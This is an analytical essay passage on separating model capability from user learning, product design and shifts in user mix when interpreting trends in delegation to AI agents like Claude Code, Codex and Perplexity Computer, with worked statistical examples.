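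The comparison also leaves out everyone who gave up, which makes the experienced group look better. Suppose half of all new users succeed 78% of the time and the other half 62%, so the average is 70%. Six months later, 90% of the first half are still using Claude, but 30% of the second half are. The average among those who remain is 74%, which is 4 points higher even though nobody has improved. Anthropic names both problems and expects to separate them from learning as it collects more data. Following the same accounts from their first week would help most, because it would show whether each person's success rate rises.

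### Knowing the subject and knowing the AI

Experience with a product is different from expertise in the task it is used for. In its study of Claude Code sessions, Anthropic had a model rate each user's apparent expertise in the task on a five-point scale. The rating is specific to the task, so a senior engineer asking a first question about Rust, a programming language, counts as a beginner. An accountant who has never used Python still counts as an expert if they tell Claude exactly which reconciliation rules a script must follow and notice the case it gets wrong.

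Each message from an expert led to about 12 actions and roughly 3,200 words of output, compared with five actions and 600 words for novices. Much of the gap in actions reflects the kinds of sessions experts have. After adjusting for the type and value of the work, the month, the user's occupation and the model family, Anthropic found 9% more actions for each step up the expertise scale. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that compounds to about 41% more actions, compared with 140% before adjustment.

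Anthropic measures results more strictly in this study than in its chat reports. A session counts as a verified success only if a model judges that the user achieved their goal and the transcript contains hard evidence, such as passing tests, a commit that matches the work, or the user's explicit confirmation. The rates below, all from this study, compare sessions that share the same kind of work, subject, estimated value, month and broad occupational group of the user.

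| Outcome | Novice | Intermediate to expert |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| At least partial success after running into trouble | 60% | 80–81% |
| Failed with no code written, after running into trouble | 19% | 5–7% |

Most of the improvement comes between novice and intermediate users, so a working knowledge of the subject seems enough to get most of the benefit. When a session goes wrong, someone who understands the problem can tell the agent what to try next, while a novice is more likely to give up.

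The gap in verified success probably exaggerates the difference in results. Intermediate users are more likely to have tests to run and to commit their work, and both count as evidence of success. A novice's program may be equally good but have neither. On the looser measure, novices succeed 77% of the time and intermediate users 91%, which is still a considerable gap but far from a doubling.

The expertise ratings may also depend on how the session went. A model assigns them based on how precise the instructions are, what the user asks Claude to verify, and whether the user corrects Claude more often than Claude corrects the user. If Claude misunderstands a request and the session becomes confused, a knowledgeable user could seem less expert. People also learn to give precise instructions and ask for sensible checks by working with AI, so a high rating can reflect subject knowledge, skill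 with agents, or both.

To tell them apart, Anthropic would need to compare people with the same subject knowledge but different tenure. Its results by occupation instead come fairly close to comparing people with different subject knowledge but similar tenure. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else. Training in programming therefore makes only a small difference, and the gap stayed the same over the seven months of the study.

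People can learn how to brief an agent in weeks, but few go from novice to expert in accounting between October and April. Growing subject knowledge is therefore unlikely to explain a rapid rise in delegation. Even if every user had moved up a full step on the scale, the adjusted figures imply only about 9% more actions per message.

### When the AI stays the same

Developers say that experience makes them more willing to delegate. Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt (2026), in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*, surveyed developers in August and September 2026. Among those who used coding agents, 68% agreed that the more experience they gained with AI tools, the more of their work they were willing to let the tools do. The sample wasn't representative, and almost two thirds of the respondents who named a country worked in Germany. Even with a better sample, the answers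 may reflect the developers' own learning, better tools, or a mixture that they couldn't separate themselves, because the tools improved while they were gaining experience.

Long professional experience doesn't lead people to delegate everything to AI. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) reports on observations of 13 developers and a survey of 99, all with at least three years in the profession. These developers planned the work, supervised agents closely, gave them only a few tasks at a time and kept them away from core business logic. However, their experience was mostly in writing software, and the agents of 2025 were weaker than today's.

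A cleaner test keeps the AI fixed while people use it repeatedly. Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati (2026) did this in *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* with 56 students in Milan, most of them computer scientists. Each student watched seven short videos. After each video, they answered a question about the order of events, inspected an answer that supposedly came from an AI but that the researchers had prepared in advance, and chose what they would do with a similar task in future: reject the AI's help, use it and check the result, or delegate fully.

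With each successive task, the odds of choosing a stronger form of delegation (the chance of choosing it divided by the chance of not choosing it) rose by 22%. From the first task to the seventh, the odds would rise about 3.3-fold. A student with a 10% chance of choosing full delegation on the first task would have a 27% chance on the seventh, if their trust in the AI stayed the same. The estimate is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the increase per task runs from 2% to 45%, which would put the chance on the seventh task anywhere between 11% and 51%.

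Trust didn't rise in the same way over the session. Chiatti and colleagues, who treat the result as exploratory, say that the students may have learned the task, grown comfortable with AI help or become tired, and that the study's design can't distinguish these explanations. The choices were also hypothetical, so students who chose full delegation saved no effort and risked no mistakes. Even so, the students seem to have become more willing to delegate within about 15 minutes, although the AI hadn't improved.

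Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied a more realistic task over a longer period in *DoubleAgents*. Their system helps to organise a series of talks by tracking who has replied, proposing next steps and drafting emails. Ten people used it on two consecutive days to arrange a simulated seminar. On a seven-point scale, their comfort with letting it draft emails rose from about 5.7 to nearly 6.8, and their reliance on it rose from 4.90 after the first day to 5.75 after the second. They were much less comfortable letting it send emails without review. That rating rose from about 3 to 4.3, but barely changed for emails asking a speaker to clarify something, where the system has to work out what is missing.

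Two organisers then used the system for three real events lasting between 4 and 12 days. They kept the final say over every action but became willing to hand over more of the work. They said this was because they could read and edit the rules the system followed. One had to go back to the simulator partway through because real invitees behaved in ways the practice runs hadn't covered.

The system in this study turned users' corrections into saved rules and email templates, so by the second day it wrote more like the person it was working for. One participant noticed needing to make fewer edits. Some of the users' growing comfort was therefore a reasonable response to better drafts. Commercial agents can change in the same way when people save instructions for later use, which makes it harder to tell how much of the change in delegation comes from the user learning and how much from the product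 adapting.

### How much of the trend learning could explain

Learning could account for a large part of the move away from step-by-step approval. Use of auto-approve in Claude Code doubled as users gained experience, and habit and the search for the right setting would increase it even if the model didn't change.

The tenure figures allow a rough estimate of how much this learning could lengthen the longest turns. Suppose that only sessions on auto-approve produce very long turns, and that every user goes from newcomer to 750 sessions. The share of sessions on auto-approve then doubles, and so does the number of very long turns. If turns become rarer with length at the rate in the Jellyfish data, the 99.9th percentile rises from 25 minutes to about 36. Between October 2025 and January 2026, it actually rose to over 45 minutes. This kind of learning could explain about half of the increase,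 but only if everyone became a very heavy user within three months. In fact, newcomers kept arriving and lowering the average. The estimate would be somewhat higher if people also learned to set larger tasks.

Learning by the original users explains less of the growth in very large Codex requests. Johnston and colleagues found a fivefold rise in all weekly users. If individual accounts grew as fast, at most about a fifth of those active in May were also active in December. Even if all these earlier users sent an eight-hour request in May, about 7% of the newer users would also have had to send one for the overall share to reach 25.6%. That 7% is more than three times the share among all users in December. If 40% of the earlier users sent one, which is more plausible, the share among newer users would be 22%.

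The newer users had up to five months to learn, and some had surely practised on other agents. They could also copy what others had worked out, because Codex lets people share reusable instructions, called skills. The proportion of weekly users who used at least one skill rose from 5.4% on 1 March to 26.6% on 11 June. Someone who starts with a colleague's instructions can delegate like an experienced user in the first week, so comparisons by tenure miss this kind of learning. Learning from shared skills could be important, but it depends on the product as well as the user, and nobody has measured how much it increases the size of people's requests.

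Delegation may rise because users learn rather than because models improve, but that learning still provides some indirect evidence of how capable the model already was. A developer who turns on auto-approve after 300 sessions does so partly because of how those sessions went. If the agent had kept deleting the wrong files, the developer would have learned to watch it more closely. When people delegate more as they get to know a model, it was probably better than they first assumed, at least for those who kept using it. This isn't evidence that models improved in the meantime, and approvals given out of habit are only weak evidence about the model.

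Researchers could remove most of the effect of practice with the product by comparing users who reached the same stage, such as their tenth session, before a new model came out with users who reached it afterward. If the later group gave the agent larger tasks and got equally good results, more time with the product couldn't be the reason, although they might have learned from other people or from another company's agent.

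## Separating the model from the product around it

Even if two users are equally practiced with AI, one may delegate more because their software is better. A model in a chat window can only suggest how to fix a broken invoices page, while the same model in a coding agent can edit the files and run the tests. Researchers can find out how much the product matters by comparing the same model in different products.

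### Claude in chat and in Claude Code

In its June 2026 report, Anthropic compared its products on its 1-to-5 autonomy scale. Websites, games and presentations scored high because Claude has to choose among many possible results. Claude Code averaged 0.37 points higher than chat and Cowork combined. It scored higher for 26 of the 31 kinds of output, and the gap was 0.53 points for scripts and code snippets.

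Some of the gap exists simply because people make different things in the two places. Anthropic separated that part from the part that remains when people make the same things. An invented example with only two kinds of output shows how this can be done:

| | Explanations | Apps | Average autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 80% of conversations, autonomy 2.00 | 20%, autonomy 3.00 | 2.20 |
| Claude Code | 68% of conversations, autonomy 2.25 | 32%, autonomy 3.25 | 2.57 |

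Autonomy is 0.25 points higher in Claude Code for both kinds of output, so the averages would differ by 0.25 if people made the same mix of things in both products. The other 0.12 points arise because apps score a full point higher than explanations, and their share of outputs is 12 percentage points larger in Claude Code. In Anthropic's real data, too, roughly two thirds of the gap comes from people delegating more when they make the same kind of thing, and one third from the different mix of outputs.

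Blog posts and articles are the clearest case. Anthropic found that people made similar requests in Claude Code and in chat or Cowork, but the median chat or Cowork conversation took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session had a single human prompt. This doesn't necessarily mean that Claude Code's first drafts were better. A chat user who wants to change the opening paragraph usually sends another message. Claude Code can save the article as a file, which the writer can edit without the session recording the changes.

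The model could also explain part of the gap. Opus, a stronger and more expensive class of model than Sonnet, was used in 54% of Claude Code sessions but only 10% of chat and Cowork conversations. When Anthropic compared only conversations that used Sonnet, Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher. Anthropic concludes that the product probably matters more than the model.

The same figures are also consistent with the model and the product mattering about equally. If the product adds 0.26 points whichever model people use, the remaining 0.11 points must come from the 44-percentage-point difference in how often people use Opus. That would require Opus sessions to score about 0.25 points higher than others in the same product (0.44 × 0.25 = 0.11). Switching everyone to Opus would then raise autonomy about as much as moving everyone from chat to Claude Code. Sonnet and Opus are both current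 models, so comparing them gives little evidence of how much models have improved since last year.

A more serious problem is that people choose which product to use. Someone who wants to think through an argument will probably use chat, while someone who needs six product announcements written quickly may prefer Claude Code. If they swapped products, they would keep some of their working habits. The 0.26-point gap on Sonnet therefore includes both the effect of the product and the preferences of its users. Comparing users of the same model doesn't separate the two, but randomly assigning people to products would.

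### The same request sent to two products

Data from Perplexity, an AI search company, remove some of this problem. Its Search product answers questions using the web, while its Computer product is an agent that carries out whole tasks. In *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work*, Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues (2026) looked for people who had opened a session in each product with almost the same message. They used 10,000 pairs of sessions whose first messages had a similarity score above 0.99, where 1 is a perfect match, according to Yang's article of the same title about the study. Because each pair comes from one person making one request, differences in skill or in the task can't explain much of the result.

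Computer worked for an average of 26 minutes per session, and Search for 33 seconds, so a small change in which product people use could greatly change a company's average running time. If all sessions started in Search and 5% of them moved to Computer, the average would rise from 33 seconds to 109, even if people asked for the same things.

Computer also paused for the user in 38% of sessions, mostly to request approval or ask a question, compared with 0.8% for Search. Users stopped it about as often as they stopped Search, in 3.7% of sessions against 3.4%. Yang sees this as a sign that people trust Computer to finish. That may be right, since a 26-minute run gives them far more time to intervene, but some users were probably just doing something else.

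Yang and colleagues also estimate that Computer cut the time needed for a task from 269 minutes to 36. The 36 minutes include 26 of work by Computer and an assumed 10 of human supervision. To get the 269, the researchers counted the steps Computer carried out beyond searching and estimated how long an experienced person would take to do each by hand. An agent that takes unnecessary steps would therefore appear to save more time. A separate estimate by a language model gave similar results, but nobody timed people doing the tasks. Computer would still be faster if the estimated times for the manual steps were several times too high.

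The results on quality are harder to interpret. Users expressed dissatisfaction 55% less often with Computer than with Search, judging by the tone of their next message. But people may have sent a request to Computer because Search had just answered it poorly, which would overrepresent bad Search sessions in the matched pairs.

The Perplexity comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the product, because the two products may run on different models. PPC Land's *Perplexity co-authored the study that praises its own AI agents* notes that the study compares a newer, paid agent with an older, free assistant, and that three of its four authors work for Perplexity. Some of the difference in running time may therefore come from a stronger model. But progress over time can't explain the difference, since both products were in use during the same three months.

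Computer also seems to change which tasks people attempt. The researchers compared 5,000 Search queries with 5,000 Computer queries from the same users. Between 23% and 41% of the Computer queries involved a kind of work that didn't appear in Search, depending on how strictly the researchers defined a match. Computer queries were also more likely to fall outside the user's main occupation and to combine several connected tasks. A change in users can't explain these differences, because the same people used both products. Users may have saved their ambitious tasks for the product built to handle them, but a company that launched such a product would still see requests get larger.

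### Which model people choose for which task

If people delegate more to models they think are stronger, that should be visible within a single product. Paying Claude.ai users can choose between classes of model, with Sonnet as the default. In its March 2026 report, Anthropic found that these users chose Opus for 55% of computing tasks and 45% of educational ones.

Anthropic also linked each task to the average hourly wage of the US workers who do it. For every extra $10 of hourly wage, Opus's share of use was 1.5 percentage points higher on Claude.ai and 2.8 points higher in the API. At those rates, Opus's share would be 7.5 points higher on Claude.ai, and 14 points higher in the API, for an $80-an-hour task than for a $30-an-hour task.

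People seem to believe that Opus is better, and that this matters more for some tasks than others. That belief could come from Anthropic's marketing or the higher price. API customers have stronger reasons to check, because they pay for every token. A firm that runs the same job thousands of times can compare the results and use the cheaper model wherever the difference is too small to matter. We would expect the steeper rise in the API if users were responding to real differences in ability.

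But the pattern could also appear if nobody switched models. If programmers use Opus for every task and teachers always use Sonnet, computing tasks will have a higher Opus share than educational ones. Researchers would need to follow individual accounts to see whether people choose a different model for more valuable work. Wages are also an imperfect guide to difficulty, since well-paid professionals write many routine emails.

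Despite these doubts, the results support the claim that people tend to give more valuable work to the model they consider stronger, which is one step in the argument from capability to delegation. The effect is modest, so habit and the default setting probably matter a lot too.

This also makes it risky to judge models by their success rates in ordinary use. Suppose Opus succeeds on 90% of easy tasks and 60% of hard ones, while Sonnet succeeds on 85% and 50%. If 80% of Opus's tasks are hard but only 20% of Sonnet's are, Opus will succeed 66% of the time and Sonnet 78%, although Opus is better at both kinds of task.

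### How Codex changed in early 2026

The product around a model can also change while researchers are measuring a trend. Codex changed a great deal in the months when requests for very large tasks became common.

In early February, OpenAI launched the Codex desktop app for Mac, which *Introducing the Codex app* describes as a "command center for agents". Users can run several agents side by side, each with its own copy of the code so that they don't overwrite one another's work. They can also schedule jobs to run in the background. At launch, OpenAI temporarily opened Codex to people on ChatGPT's Free plan and its cheap Go plan, and doubled usage limits for paying Codex users. Usage limits can also affect delegation, and some Claude subscribers may choose Sonnet to avoid reaching theirs.

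The number of users grew quickly after the launch. The figures below come from TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches Codex Desktop App for Windows* and OpenAI's *Codex for (almost) everything* (2026) and *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026). The February figure is calculated from OpenAI's statement that the number had grown more than sixfold by June.

| Date in 2026 | Change to Codex | Weekly users |
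|---|---|---|
| Early February | Mac app, access for Free and Go users | About 0.8 million |
| 4 March | Windows app | Over 1.6 million |
| 16 April | Codex can operate the user's computer, remember preferences and take on repeated work | Over 3 million |
| 2 June | – | Over 5 million |

The number of users first doubled in about a month. Doubling again would have taken nearly seven weeks at the pace of March and early April, and about nine weeks at the pace after that. Growth was fastest just after the app and free access arrived, but because they arrived together, we can't tell from these figures which mattered more. The figures also measure the number of users, not how much work each person delegated.

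A demonstration in OpenAI's announcement also shows how product features can lengthen an agent's work. Codex used more than 7 million tokens to build a racing game, starting from a single user prompt. It had one skill for generating images and another for developing web games. After the first prompt, it received messages picked at random from a list of ten, including an instruction to play the game, find missing features and add them. The model did the programming, but without those messages it would have stopped much earlier.

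Ordinary users also took up skills. Johnston and colleagues found that the fivefold rise in skill use between March and June came mainly from custom skills, which people write for their own procedures, and from plugins, which can connect Codex to services such as Google Drive. By June, 25.7% of individual users, 30.4% of organisational users and 96.2% of OpenAI's staff used at least one skill in a week. Some may not have chosen to do so, because Codex can also select a skill automatically.

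A skill saves the user from explaining a job each time, so it can make larger tasks worth delegating without any change in the model. Skills could therefore account for some of the growth in eight-hour requests. In May, 25.6% of individual users sent at least one such request, and almost the same share used a skill in a week in June, but Johnston and colleagues don't report how much the two groups overlap. If eight-hour requests grew just as quickly among people who never used a skill, skills couldn't be the main cause.

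### Whether better products count as capability

The app's effect on the trend may itself be partly due to better models, so it isn't entirely a rival explanation. OpenAI argues that it built the app because models had become able to handle long, complex tasks, which older tools weren't designed to supervise. An app for managing ten agents would be of little use if each got stuck after a minute. If better models made the app worthwhile, removing the app's effect from the trend also removes some of the effect of better models.

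Suppose, for illustration, that an old and a new model each attempt the same day-long job in an old and a new product, with these success rates:

| | Old product | New product |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20% | 25% |
| New model | 40% | 80% |

The new model alone raises the success rate by 20 percentage points, the new product alone by 5, and the two together by 60. Of those 60 points, 35 appear only when both are present, so there is no single correct way to divide the credit. A test that kept the old product would measure the new model's contribution as 20 points, even though the model adds 55 in the new product.

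However, holding the product fixed doesn't always underestimate the model's contribution. A new product that makes the agent write a plan before every edit might help an old, weak model that loses track of its task, but add nothing for a new, strong model that doesn't. Switching to the new model would then appear to improve results more in the old product than in the new product.

Product changes also differ in how much they depend on the model. A Windows version or free access would bring in more users with almost any model. Running several agents for hours depends much more on the model being reliable. Letting agents act without approval by default is somewhere in between, since it would raise recorded autonomy with any model, but few companies would risk it with one that often deleted the wrong files.

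OpenAI's announcement also describes a gap between what models can do and how easily people can use them. If that gap existed before the app, some of the later growth in delegation came from abilities the models already had. The same thing happens when users gradually learn what a model can do.

The most direct test would be to run last year's model in this year's product on the large jobs that people now delegate. If it completed most of them, changes to the product would explain most of the increase in what people delegate. If it failed, the improvement in the model must have been necessary, even if the changes to the product were necessary too.

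### When a model arrives or disappears

A model release is the closest everyday equivalent of this test, because the model changes on a known date while most of the users and much of the product stay the same for at least a few days. Comparing the weeks just before and after a release would leave little time for people to gain experience. But it would miss users who take months to try larger jobs, and it might exaggerate the new model's effect if enthusiasts save difficult work for the launch.

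The published figures don't allow a comparison this precise. OpenAI reports that Codex usage doubled in the roughly seven weeks between the release of the GPT-5.2-Codex model in mid-December 2025 and the launch of the app. But the number of users grew at about the same pace in March and early April, so the doubling isn't clearly an effect of the new model. It also doesn't show whether people delegated larger tasks.

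Anthropic's study of Claude Code spans several model releases, but its sample averages fewer than two sessions for each of its 235,000 people, so it can't show how most people's use changed when a new model arrived. The sample Anthropic drew for METR is better suited to that question.

Withdrawing a model would test its effect on delegation better than releasing one. People tend to delegate more as they gain experience, products improve and trust grows, so any of these could contribute to a rise after a release, but they can't easily explain a sudden fall. If people delegated smaller tasks as soon as a strong model was withdrawn, and larger ones again when it returned, the model would be by far the most likely reason.

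This happened in mid-June 2026, when the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned at the start of July. The Perplexity data end on 27 May and the Codex data on 11 June, so neither study can show whether people moved to other companies' models during the withdrawal. Anthropic's records could show what happened to the size and success of tasks among people who stayed.

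Habit might hide some of the effect over so short a period. Developers used to delegating day-long jobs may have kept doing so with the weaker model, and the success rate would then have fallen before the size of requests did. Others may have postponed their hardest work until the stronger models returned. That would exaggerate both the fall in June and the recovery in July, so researchers would need to check whether large requests in July rose above their earlier level and then dropped back.

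## Changes in who uses AI

Recorded delegation to AI can change simply because different people are using it, even if the model, the product and each user's habits stay the same. When Anthropic compared Claude Code with chat, it separated differences in the mix of outputs from differences in how people worked on each kind of output. Researchers can use the same method to compare one product at two dates.

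Take an invented coding agent with two groups of users. Experienced users bring tasks that would take a person 60 minutes, and newcomers bring 15-minute tasks. Over six months, both groups become more ambitious and their tasks grow by 20%, but many newcomers also arrive:

| | Experienced users | Newcomers | Average task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 80% of tasks, 60 minutes each | 20% of tasks, 15 minutes each | 51 minutes |
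| After | 50% of tasks, 72 minutes each | 50% of tasks, 18 minutes each | 45 minutes |

The average falls by 6 minutes although both groups are handing over larger tasks. If a better model caused the 20% growth, someone who saw only the average would miss the improvement and might think the model had got worse.

A change in the mix of users can also look like progress. If each group contributes half the tasks, at the original sizes, the average is 37.5 minutes. If newcomers then lose interest and the experienced users' share returns to 80%, the average rises 36% to 51 minutes, although neither the model nor anyone's habits have changed.

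### Splitting a change in an average

Let *s* be a group's share of all tasks and *x* the average size of its tasks. The overall average is the sum of *s* × *x* over the groups, and its change splits exactly into two parts:

change in average = sum of (change in *s* × midpoint of *x*) + sum of (change in *x* × midpoint of *s*).

Each midpoint is halfway between the old and new values. The first sum is the effect of the mix, and the second is the change within groups. In the example, the mix contributes −0.3 × 66 + 0.3 × 16.5, or about −14.9 minutes, and growth within groups contributes 12 × 0.65 + 3 × 0.35, or about +8.9 minutes, for a total fall of 6 minutes.

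Using midpoints is a convention. Growth within groups would add 10.2 minutes with the old shares as weights and 7.5 minutes with the new shares. The effect is positive either way here, but its reported size depends on which weights an analyst chooses.

Splitting users by experience can also mislead if people move between groups. Suppose a few newcomers delegate 30-minute tasks, which are longer than the newcomers' average but shorter than the experienced users' average. Once these people count as experienced, the average falls in both groups. Both groups then seem to delegate shorter tasks, although nobody has changed what they delegate. Groups defined by tenure are especially prone to this, since everyone who keeps using the agent eventually moves from one to the other.

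### Simpler prompts on Claude.ai

There is a similar puzzle in Anthropic's March 2026 report, which found that work on Claude.ai had become slightly simpler since November 2025, even though the company had released a stronger model during that time. The table combines the report's figures with more detailed ones from Business Data Solutions.

| Claude.ai conversations | November 2025 | February 2026 |
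|---|---|---|
| Work | 46% | 45% |
| Personal use | 35% | 42% |
| Coursework | 19% | 12% |
| Average US hourly wage for the task | $48.30 | $47.90 |
| Schooling needed to understand the prompt | 12.2 years | 11.9 years |
| Estimated human time | 185.5 minutes | 183.8 minutes |
| Autonomy (1 to 5) | 3.38 | 3.41 |

The average wage fell by $0.40 after November. Anthropic describes a larger fall, from $49.30 to $47.90, but as PPC Land notes, the higher figure comes from the first Economic Index report, more than a year earlier.

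Weekends can't explain the rise in personal use, because both samples ran from a Thursday to a Thursday. School holidays explain a little of it. Anthropic reports that the coursework share fell by 5 percentage points in countries where classes were in session and by 12 points where most students were on break. If coursework would have fallen by 5 points everywhere without the holidays, the holidays account for only about 2 of the 7 points by which it fell overall. Removing that much coursework would raise the personal share from 35% to about 36%, well short of the observed 42%.

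New casual users probably account for more of the change. Sign-ups increased from around February, when Anthropic's Super Bowl ads ran. The tasks most typical of recent users included writing haikus, checking sports scores and suggesting food for a party, while those most typical of long-standing users included AI research and startup fundraising.

A shift from older accounts to newer ones wouldn't be enough to explain the rise in personal use, though. In February, personal use made up 44.3% of conversations for people who had joined within the past six months and 40.3% for everyone else. Even if newcomers had replaced every long-standing user, the personal share would have risen by only 4 points. February's newcomers may have been more casual than November's, and sorting people only by tenure would group them together and make that difference look like a change in behaviour.

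The mix of tasks on Claude.ai also changed because programmers moved work elsewhere. Since August 2025, the share of computing and mathematical tasks has fallen by 18% on Claude.ai and risen by 14% in the API, which includes Claude Code. Computing work pays well, so the average wage of tasks on Claude.ai falls when there is less of it. If $40-an-hour tasks replaced $60-an-hour coding in 2% of conversations, the average would fall by $0.40, which equals the whole decline since November.

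The two-minute fall in human time is similarly weak evidence that people were delegating less. Roughly 7% of conversations switched from coursework to personal use. If personal tasks were 25 minutes shorter on average than coursework, that switch alone would cut the average by 1.75 minutes. If they were an hour shorter, the switch would cut it by about 4 minutes, and tasks of at least one kind must have become longer for the average to fall by only two.

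Autonomy rose even though prompts became simpler. New users can't explain much of the rise, because their conversations averaged 3.42, against 3.40 for long-standing users. The shift toward factual questions and away from coding would probably have lowered the score, since Anthropic later found that questions and answers involve little autonomy and building apps involves a lot. People may therefore have left more decisions to Claude on comparable work. But the rise was only 0.03 points, less than a tenth of the gap between Claude Code and chat, and slightly inconsistent labelling could produce it.

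### How one coding job becomes hundreds of records

A code fix that would have been one conversation on Claude.ai becomes many API calls in Claude Code. Anthropic counts each call separately, which can greatly inflate coding's share of API use. Suppose businesses use the API to answer 900 customer emails, at one call each, and to complete 10 coding jobs, at 90 calls each. Coding makes up about 1% of the jobs but half of the calls. If an update makes the coding agent work in smaller steps and use twice as many calls, coding's share of calls rises to two thirds, even though the number of coding jobs hasn't changed.

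Splitting a coding job into several calls can also make coding look more varied, because one call might count as analysing a program, the next as modifying it and a third as testing it. Coding's total share then grows without any single task dominating. Anthropic gives this as the reason the ten most common tasks made up about a third of API records in both November and February, even though coding on the API had increased. On Claude.ai, the share of the ten most common tasks fell from 24% to 19%, partly because some coding had moved off the platform.

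Moving coding work from Claude.ai to the API can make API work look more valuable. Between November and February, the average wage associated with API tasks rose from $50.40 to $50.70, according to Business Data Solutions, while the Claude.ai average fell. If coding pays more than the average task on both, the move lowers the Claude.ai average and raises the API average, even if every programmer does the same work as before. Combining the two sources wouldn't fully solve the problem, because Claude.ai use is measured in conversations and API use in calls.

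### Newcomers to coding agents

Anthropic says Claude Code's weekly active users doubled between January and mid-February 2026. Amplifying notes that the company gave no absolute number. At most half of the weekly users in mid-February could have been weekly users at the start of the year.

That much growth could hide a large change among established users. If newcomers use auto-approve in 20% of sessions and experienced users in 40%, roughly as in Anthropic's tenure figures, and each group accounts for half of sessions, the overall rate is 30%. If newcomers' share then rose to three quarters, the overall rate would fall to 25%. Experienced users would have to raise their rate from 40% to 60% to bring the overall rate back to 30%.

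For the same reason, newcomers may have kept the median turn length steady while established users let the agent work for longer.

Between August 2025 and early June 2026, the number of non-developers using OpenAI's Codex grew 137-fold through individual accounts and 189-fold through organisations. Among OpenAI's own staff, where many non-developers had started earlier, the number grew 12-fold.

The method may exaggerate this growth. Johnston and colleagues had a model label each request and classified users by their most common label in the 30 days before 11 June. Someone who tried Codex in August and soon gave up would have no requests from that period, so the August count may leave them out. If half of August's non-developers quit, the true growth for individual accounts would be about 69-fold. Even then, nearly all of June's non-developers would be new, so comparing the average non-developer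 in August with the average one in June would mostly compare different people.

These newcomers probably don't account for all of the rise in very large Codex requests. The non-developer user types that Johnston and colleagues list add up to roughly 40% of individual users in June. If only 2.1% of developers had sent an eight-hour request in May, the same as the overall share in December, about 60% of non-developers would have had to send one to bring May's overall share to 25.6%. That seems very unlikely, so developers probably sent more of these requests too. The calculation doesn't rule out a change in the kind of developer using Codex.

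Better models may have caused some of the growth in non-developers. People who can't read code have little use for an agent whose mistakes only a programmer can spot, but they may start using it once it makes fewer mistakes. Adjusting for the change in users would then also remove evidence of the improvement that attracted them. But OpenAI launched desktop apps and opened Codex to free accounts during the same period, so the growth alone is not strong evidence of better models.

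### Similar models, very different use

Among people who use ChatGPT or Codex, the share who use Codex varies enormously. These figures from Johnston and colleagues are for June 2026:

| | Individual users | Organisational users | OpenAI staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used Codex in the past 28 days | Under 1% | 17.3% | Nearly all |
| Share of output tokens produced in Codex | 16.5% | 63.3% | 99.8% |

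Johnston and colleagues argue that capability alone can't explain such differences, and that adoption also depends on managers' expectations, workers' skills, ways of checking the results, and access to the right files and systems.

Part of the gap arises because ChatGPT's individual users include many people who want a recipe or some advice and have no work to give an agent. Comparing people in the same job removes much of this effect, but large gaps remain. At organisations outside OpenAI, the average engineer produces 26.8% of their output tokens in Codex, compared with 99% at OpenAI. For lawyers, the figures are 1.9% and more than 85%.

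Even these comparisons may overstate how much less outsiders delegate than OpenAI's staff do. An engineer who does all their coding with Claude Code and uses ChatGPT only for emails would count as not using agents. OpenAI's staff are much less likely to choose a competitor's product, so some of the gap may reflect which company's products people use.

OpenAI's own history also supports this argument. In the second half of 2025, AI use inside the company looked much like use at outside organisations in mid-2026. The outside organisations had newer models but had reached only about the same stage of adoption. The same level of delegation can therefore occur with quite different levels of capability.

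OpenAI's departments also adopted Codex at different times. By January 2026, engineers had moved more than half of their AI use to Codex, while Codex's share of AI use in departments such as legal and recruiting was close to zero. That share reached about 20% by early April, then rose to about 75% within a month. The company was running training sessions and improving its tools during this period, and either could have caused the jump.

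Capability could still explain some of the delay. A model may be good enough for programming months before it is good enough for legal work, so lawyers with access to the same model might reasonably wait. That explanation works less well for engineers inside and outside OpenAI, because their work is more alike. Johnston and colleagues are therefore right that capability alone can't explain the gap. But a gap between groups at one time is weak evidence of why delegation rose within each group, and better models may have contributed to the rise in all three.

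The size of the gap also depends on how the average weights heavy users. Codex produced 26.8% of the average outside engineer's tokens but 88.3% of these engineers' total tokens, because those who use it generate far more text than those who don't. When many light users join, the average per person falls, while the share of total tokens hardly changes. The trend a company reports could therefore look quite different depending on which measure it publishes.

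### Which trends outsiders can correct

The Claude.ai automation series is the easiest to correct. According to documentation on the data platform Baselight, Anthropic's public files break down use by country, US state, task, type of interaction, and combinations of these. Anthropic's data repository includes releases for both the November and February samples.

A researcher could remove the effect of a changing task mix by averaging February's automation rates for each task, weighted by November's task shares. Published automation fell from 45% in November to 44% in February. If the adjusted February figure were above 45%, people would be delegating more within the same tasks, and the changing mix would have hidden the increase. The same method can adjust for a changing mix of countries. It doesn't help with average wages, because Anthropic assigns each task a fixed US wage, so the average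 changes only when the task mix does.

The correction would be imperfect. Anthropic changed its occupational codes between the two samples, so the researcher would first have to match old tasks to new ones. The files also leave out countries with fewer than 200 conversations and regions with fewer than 100, according to *AI Economic Pulse*, an online tool built on the data. A breakdown by task also can't separate a casual newcomer from an experienced user who brings the same kind of task. Anthropic used individual records to analyze tenure, but the public files contain only totals.

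API trends are harder to correct. Anthropic's public API data are global, with no breakdown by country. Researchers can adjust for the mix of tasks, but they can't group together the calls that belong to the same job, so an agent that takes more steps would still count for more.

Anthropic began publishing monthly totals in its June 2026 report, with chat and Cowork separate from the API. Once the series covers more than a year, researchers can compare each month with the same month a year earlier, which should make it easier to account for the effect of school holidays on usage.

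Only Anthropic and OpenAI can correct the figures for the longest Claude Code turns and the largest Codex requests for changes in who uses the tools. OpenAI, for example, could take the accounts active in both December and May and publish their share of eight-hour requests in each month. New users couldn't affect that comparison, but the people who stayed would have had five more months of practice.

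## The same workers followed over time inside AI companies

An AI company's employees are a more stable group of users than the public. Their employer knows their jobs and what work they finish, and no influx of casual new users changes the average. If the same engineers delegate harder work to AI this year than last year, a change in who uses AI can't be the reason.

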